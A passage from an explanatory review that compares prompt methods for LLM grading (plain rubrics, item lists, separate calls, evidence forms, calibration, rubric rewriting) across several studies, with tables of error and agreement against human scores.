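The plain method in the RAND study puts the task, the answer and a description of each score level into a single prompt. Dev and colleagues compared it with these alternatives:

- A model rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, rules for each score and worked examples.
- The grader checks a list of required items one at a time and gives each a 0 or a 1. The total is the score.
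- A model splits the rubric into weighted criteria, and the grader scores each of them.
- Software tries out many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error on machine-written answers.

The answers were 235 school essays, 48 biology answers, 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA online, and 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, which were scored by how fully the chatbot complied. The table shows the mean absolute error as a fraction of the scoring scale, averaged over the five models. A dash marks a combination the researchers didn't test.

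| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 0.129 | 0.168 | 0.058 | 0.119 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.454 |
| Item list | – | 0.146 | 0.092 | – |
| Weighted criteria | 0.156 | – | – | 0.257 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.258 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.205 |

Splitting the rubric into weighted criteria increased the error for every model on both tasks, though by only 0.002 for GPT-4.1 on the essays. The essay criteria that Dev and colleagues publish may explain why. Structure gets 49% of the weight and language only 8%, and software had tuned these weights on machine-written essays. One criterion also requires evidence from source texts, which is not in the original rubric and which the essay tasks didn't require. A person reviewed the criteria and changed nothing. The higher error may therefore be due as much to this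 poor split as to splitting in general. A grader that invents a requirement in step 1 of the template would also be scoring essays on something the rubric doesn't include.

Judging the answer as a whole also worked better in a comparison with more closely matched prompts. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 compared answers with references, either claim by claim or as a whole. On small samples from one set of questions, every whole-answer prompt was more accurate than every claim-by-claim prompt, and allowing longer responses didn't eliminate the difference.

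The item list in the RAND study did not consistently improve grading. On the biology answers, it cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 0.263 to 0.155, but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. On the DNA orders, it made all five models worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track many requirements at once and that larger ones don't need the list.

Some of the worst results seem to come from faulty prompts, so they are weak evidence about whether structure helps. With the optimised prompt, four of the five models had exactly the same error on the DNA orders, 0.188, so they probably gave nearly every record the same score. The published version of the optimised essay prompt uses a scale of 1 to 4, although the experts had used a scale of 1 to 6.

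The rewritten essay rubric is more informative because it partly resembles the template. The grader gives a level and evidence for each of five aspects of the essay, and a bad failure on one aspect caps the score. The rewritten rubric's error was almost the same as the plain rubric's. But the grader gives the score before the evidence, so the rubric doesn't test the template's order.

### What the RAND headline measures

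According to the RAND summary, the plain rubric reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This range compares stronger models with weaker ones, not the plain rubric with the elaborate methods. On the DNA orders, the error was 0.038 for GPT-4.1 and 0.129 for the baseline, the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. On the harmful requests, it was 0.098 for GPT-4.1 and 0.346 for the baseline, an older open-weight grading model called Prometheus 1. Both baselines used the same plain rubric, apart from some extra instructions that Prometheus needs.

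The differences between methods are smaller. The plain rubric beat the next best method by about half a percentage point on the essays and nearly 9 points on the harmful requests. On the biology answers, it trailed the item list by about 2 points.

It is also unclear how much the plain grader wrote before scoring. The published rubrics for essays and harmful requests contain no instruction to give reasons, but the cost estimates include a written justification with each grade. Dev and colleagues don't say whether the justification or the grade came first. If the justification came first, the plain grader was already doing a short version of steps 3 and 4.

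The researchers left out reasoning models because these cost more, take longer and give less repeatable scores. The study is a good reason to try a plain rubric before anything more complicated. None of the five methods takes off points for faults, so the study doesn't show that a deduction list would do worse.

### Separate calls, examples and context

The RAND methods differ from the plain rubric in many ways at once. Huynh and colleagues made smaller changes, though they still introduced two of them together. They used school essays on three topics, which people had scored on four or five criteria such as ideas, organisation and word choice. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored the essays on the same criteria, using three versions of the prompt.

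The table shows Kendall's tau between the models' scores and the human scores. The averages cover all 13 combinations of topic and criterion.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, ideas | GPT-4o, average | Llama, ideas | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 0.464 | 0.549 | 0.559 | 0.574 |
| One call per criterion | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.603 |
| One call per criterion, plus examples and context | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.552 | 0.598 |

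For GPT-4o's scores on ideas, the full set of changes raised agreement by 0.088, of which separate calls account for only 0.010. The other 0.078 came when the researchers added three scored examples and extra context together, so finding out which of the two helped would require testing one without the other.

Llama's agreement on ideas stayed about level, and its average gain came entirely from the separate calls. Examples and context lowered its average slightly. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would conclude that the whole package helps both models on average, although each benefited from a different part.

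Separate calls made a much bigger difference on another task, in which the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether 250 chatbot answers had followed their instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.167 when it answered all the questions about an answer in one call to 0.464 when it answered each question in its own call. Llama's rose from 0.166 to 0.445. In a single call, both models leaned heavily towards "yes".

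This is a concern for the template, which asks for everything in one response. A grader that checks all the requirements from step 1 in one list may mark them as met too easily. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) also reports better agreement with people when models scored each criterion of graduate students' writing separately. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old models, and in the Multi-Crit test GPT-5 did slightly better when it judged all the criteria together.

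Huynh and colleagues also had the models give each essay one overall score. When they cut the number of scored examples in the prompts from between 10 and 18 to three, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one topic, fell slightly on another, and rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. The examples included explanations only on the two topics where agreement fell. This fits the idea behind step 2, that the reasons for a score are useful as well as the score, but the topics also differ in other ways.

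Two other studies suggest that extra material helps a grader whatever procedure it follows. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), six models graded work from a bioinformatics course, and their grades came closest to the teaching assistants' when the prompt contained both a rubric and graded examples. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured how often models scoring answers from 1 to 5 gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Adding a reference answer raised this from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

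### Collecting evidence before scoring

AutoSCORE tests a method similar to steps 3 and 4. In the first call, the model fills in a form with the evidence relevant to the rubric. In the second, it uses the form, the rubric and the answer to choose a score. The form records what the answer contains, so it is more like a list of strengths than of faults.

In one science task, students say which plastic stretched most in an experiment and suggest improvements. A valid conclusion earns 3 points with two improvements and 2 points with one. One student concluded that plastic B stretched most, and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The model recorded the conclusion and the suggestion about weight but left out the one about the type of plastic, and the score was 2. If the missing suggestion deserved credit, the student lost a point because of the omission. When a grader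 lists deductions instead, a missed entry raises the score.

Wang and colleagues compared AutoSCORE with a prompt that asked for a score directly, on 6,656 answers from US school tests. The table shows QWK with the human scores, first for the direct prompt and then for AutoSCORE.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
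| Biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
| English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |

All three models improved on the English answers and the essays, which have the most complex rubrics. The larger Llama got worse on science, and both Llamas got worse on biology, where the rubric only requires counting key elements.

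The researchers suggest that the biology task is too easy to benefit from extra structure. That could be true for the larger Llama, which started at 0.704, but the smaller one started at 0.087 and had plenty of room to improve. They also suggest that mistakes in the form carry over to the score. Human annotators checked a sample of the forms and found that the count of key elements was right for 86% of the biology answers, while the count of improvements to the experiment's design was right for only 72% of the science answers.

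GPT-4o's QWK on the essays rose by 37%, but only to 0.344, far below the usual threshold of 0.70. Its exact agreement with the human scores fell from 28.0% to 26.9%, although the paper's text describes a 26.9% improvement.

The direct prompt was also a weak baseline. With it, GPT-4o's essay scores differed from the human scores by 1.08 points on average. With RAND's plain rubric, they differed by roughly 0.6 points on a different set of essays scored on the same scale of 1 to 6. Besides its structure, AutoSCORE had the advantages of calling the model twice and using a form that the researchers designed by hand for each task. A fairer baseline would let the model write free-form notes before scoring. Without that comparison, the gains may show only that these models benefit from writing some analysis first.

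### No prompt worked best everywhere

The poster by Corsi and colleagues tests newer models and comes closest to the template. The researchers combined three options for each of three settings, which makes 27 prompts:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Criteria | None, short descriptions of the grade bands, or the full rubric |
| Calibration | None, the usual distribution of grades, or the distribution plus a warning that LLMs bunch their scores |
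| Scoring method | Direct, analytic or deliberative |

An analytic prompt has the model assess content, evidence and clarity separately before giving an overall mark. A deliberative prompt has the model choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, and then give a mark. Weighing the evidence this way resembles listing strengths and weaknesses before scoring, but the model doesn't deduct points for each fault.

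GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash graded 153 psychology essays from three UK universities using all 27 prompts. The prompt setting that affected error most depended on the model. For Gemini, the criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in error between prompts. For GPT, the scoring method accounted for 35%. For Claude, it accounted for 32% and calibration for 24%.

These shares are rough, and GPT's could be anywhere from 8% to 60%. They measure how much a setting mattered, not which option was better. Corsi and colleagues don't report the average error for each scoring method, so whether deliberation usually helped is unknown. GPT's marks for individual essays depended less on the prompt than the other two models' did.

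The best and worst combinations at each university show that few results from one university hold at another. Errors are root mean squared, in percentage marks. The last column shows the error from giving every essay the university's average mark.

| University | Best combination | Error | Worst combination | Error | Average mark for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric, distribution and warning, direct | 5.84 | Claude, no rubric, no calibration, direct | 10.94 | 6.95 |
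| B | GPT, full rubric, no calibration, deliberative | 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric, distribution, direct | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric, distribution and warning, direct | 6.40 | Claude, no rubric, no calibration, analytic | 10.19 | 7.02 |

Direct scoring appears in two of the best combinations and two of the worst. The best combination used deliberation at one university and had no rubric at another. The best combinations beat the average mark by only 0.6 to 1.7 marks, and these margins overstate how well the prompts work, because the researchers picked each winner from 81 combinations of model and prompt using the same 50 or so essays on which they report its error. They have kept another 611 essays for a later test.

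A grader that ranks the essays well but marks them all far too low would do worse than the average mark. The poster by Corsi and colleagues has no correlations that would distinguish such a grader from one that can't tell good essays from bad. Their conclusion that the worst prompts destroy information that a simple average would preserve may therefore be too harsh.

The result still makes it less likely that one template will suit every model and marker. This is a reason to test a deduction prompt on local essays with human marks, and then to check the best-performing prompt on essays that weren't used to choose it.

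### When graders agree with each other but not with people

Human marks are expensive, so it's tempting to improve a prompt until several graders give the same scores. Han and Kim tested whether that works:

1. A model split each rubric into smaller criteria.
2. Five graders applied these criteria to a sample of answers.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria on which the graders disagreed most, adding examples where it could.

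The researchers used human scores only to check the procedure's result. The main test used 400 news summaries that experts had rated on four qualities, including coherence and relevance. The table shows how closely the graders agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) and how closely their average score agreed with the experts' ratings (Kendall's tau).

| Rubric | Among graders | With experts |
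|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Original, split into a list | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria led to clearly higher agreement among the graders, but their agreement with the experts hardly changed. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost the opposite effect, although the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Splitting the rubric into a list didn't help either, which fits the RAND results.

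The rewritten criteria didn't produce an effect that met the researchers' preset standard on either medical answers or chatbot dialogue. Only 5 of the 34 medical criteria changed, so any effect on medical answers would have been hard to detect.

A simple model explains how agreement among graders can rise without any gain in accuracy. Let $h_i$ be the human score for answer $i$ and $g_{ij}$ the score from grader $j$:

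$$g_{ij} = h_i + c_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $c_i$ is an error that all the graders share and $e_{ij}$ is grader $j$'s own error. When graders $j$ and $k$ score the same answer, their scores differ by $e_{ij} - e_{ik}$. The shared error cancels out, so comparing graders can't reveal it. Grader $j$'s score differs from the human score by $c_i + e_{ij}$, which includes the shared error.

Suppose human examiners take 1 point off the blue-sky explanation for its unexplained term, and the rubric's only guidance on this is to consider the audience. Three graders take off 0, 1 and 2 points, so their average deduction matches the examiners'. An editor then clarifies the rubric by setting the deduction at 2. The graders now agree, but every answer with this fault scores a point too low. The editor could see that the rubric was ambiguous but could not know what the examiners meant by it.

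Repeating a run with the same prompt has a similar limitation, because a grader's scores can be stable across runs and still depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the criteria. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition between automatic graders in which one team found that reversing this order changed the scores far more than running the grader again. The team averages the scores from both orders.

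Written reasons don't guarantee a sound verdict either. In one of Han and Kim's checks, a reply was supposed to fail a criterion if it asked the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that a reply had asked them and so failed, but it still marked the criterion as met. The negative wording seems to have caused the error. A deduction prompt can avoid this problem by describing the fault directly.

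Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between graders to find the unclear parts of a rubric. They suggest using a small set of human scores, or the instructions that the original raters followed, to decide what those parts should mean.
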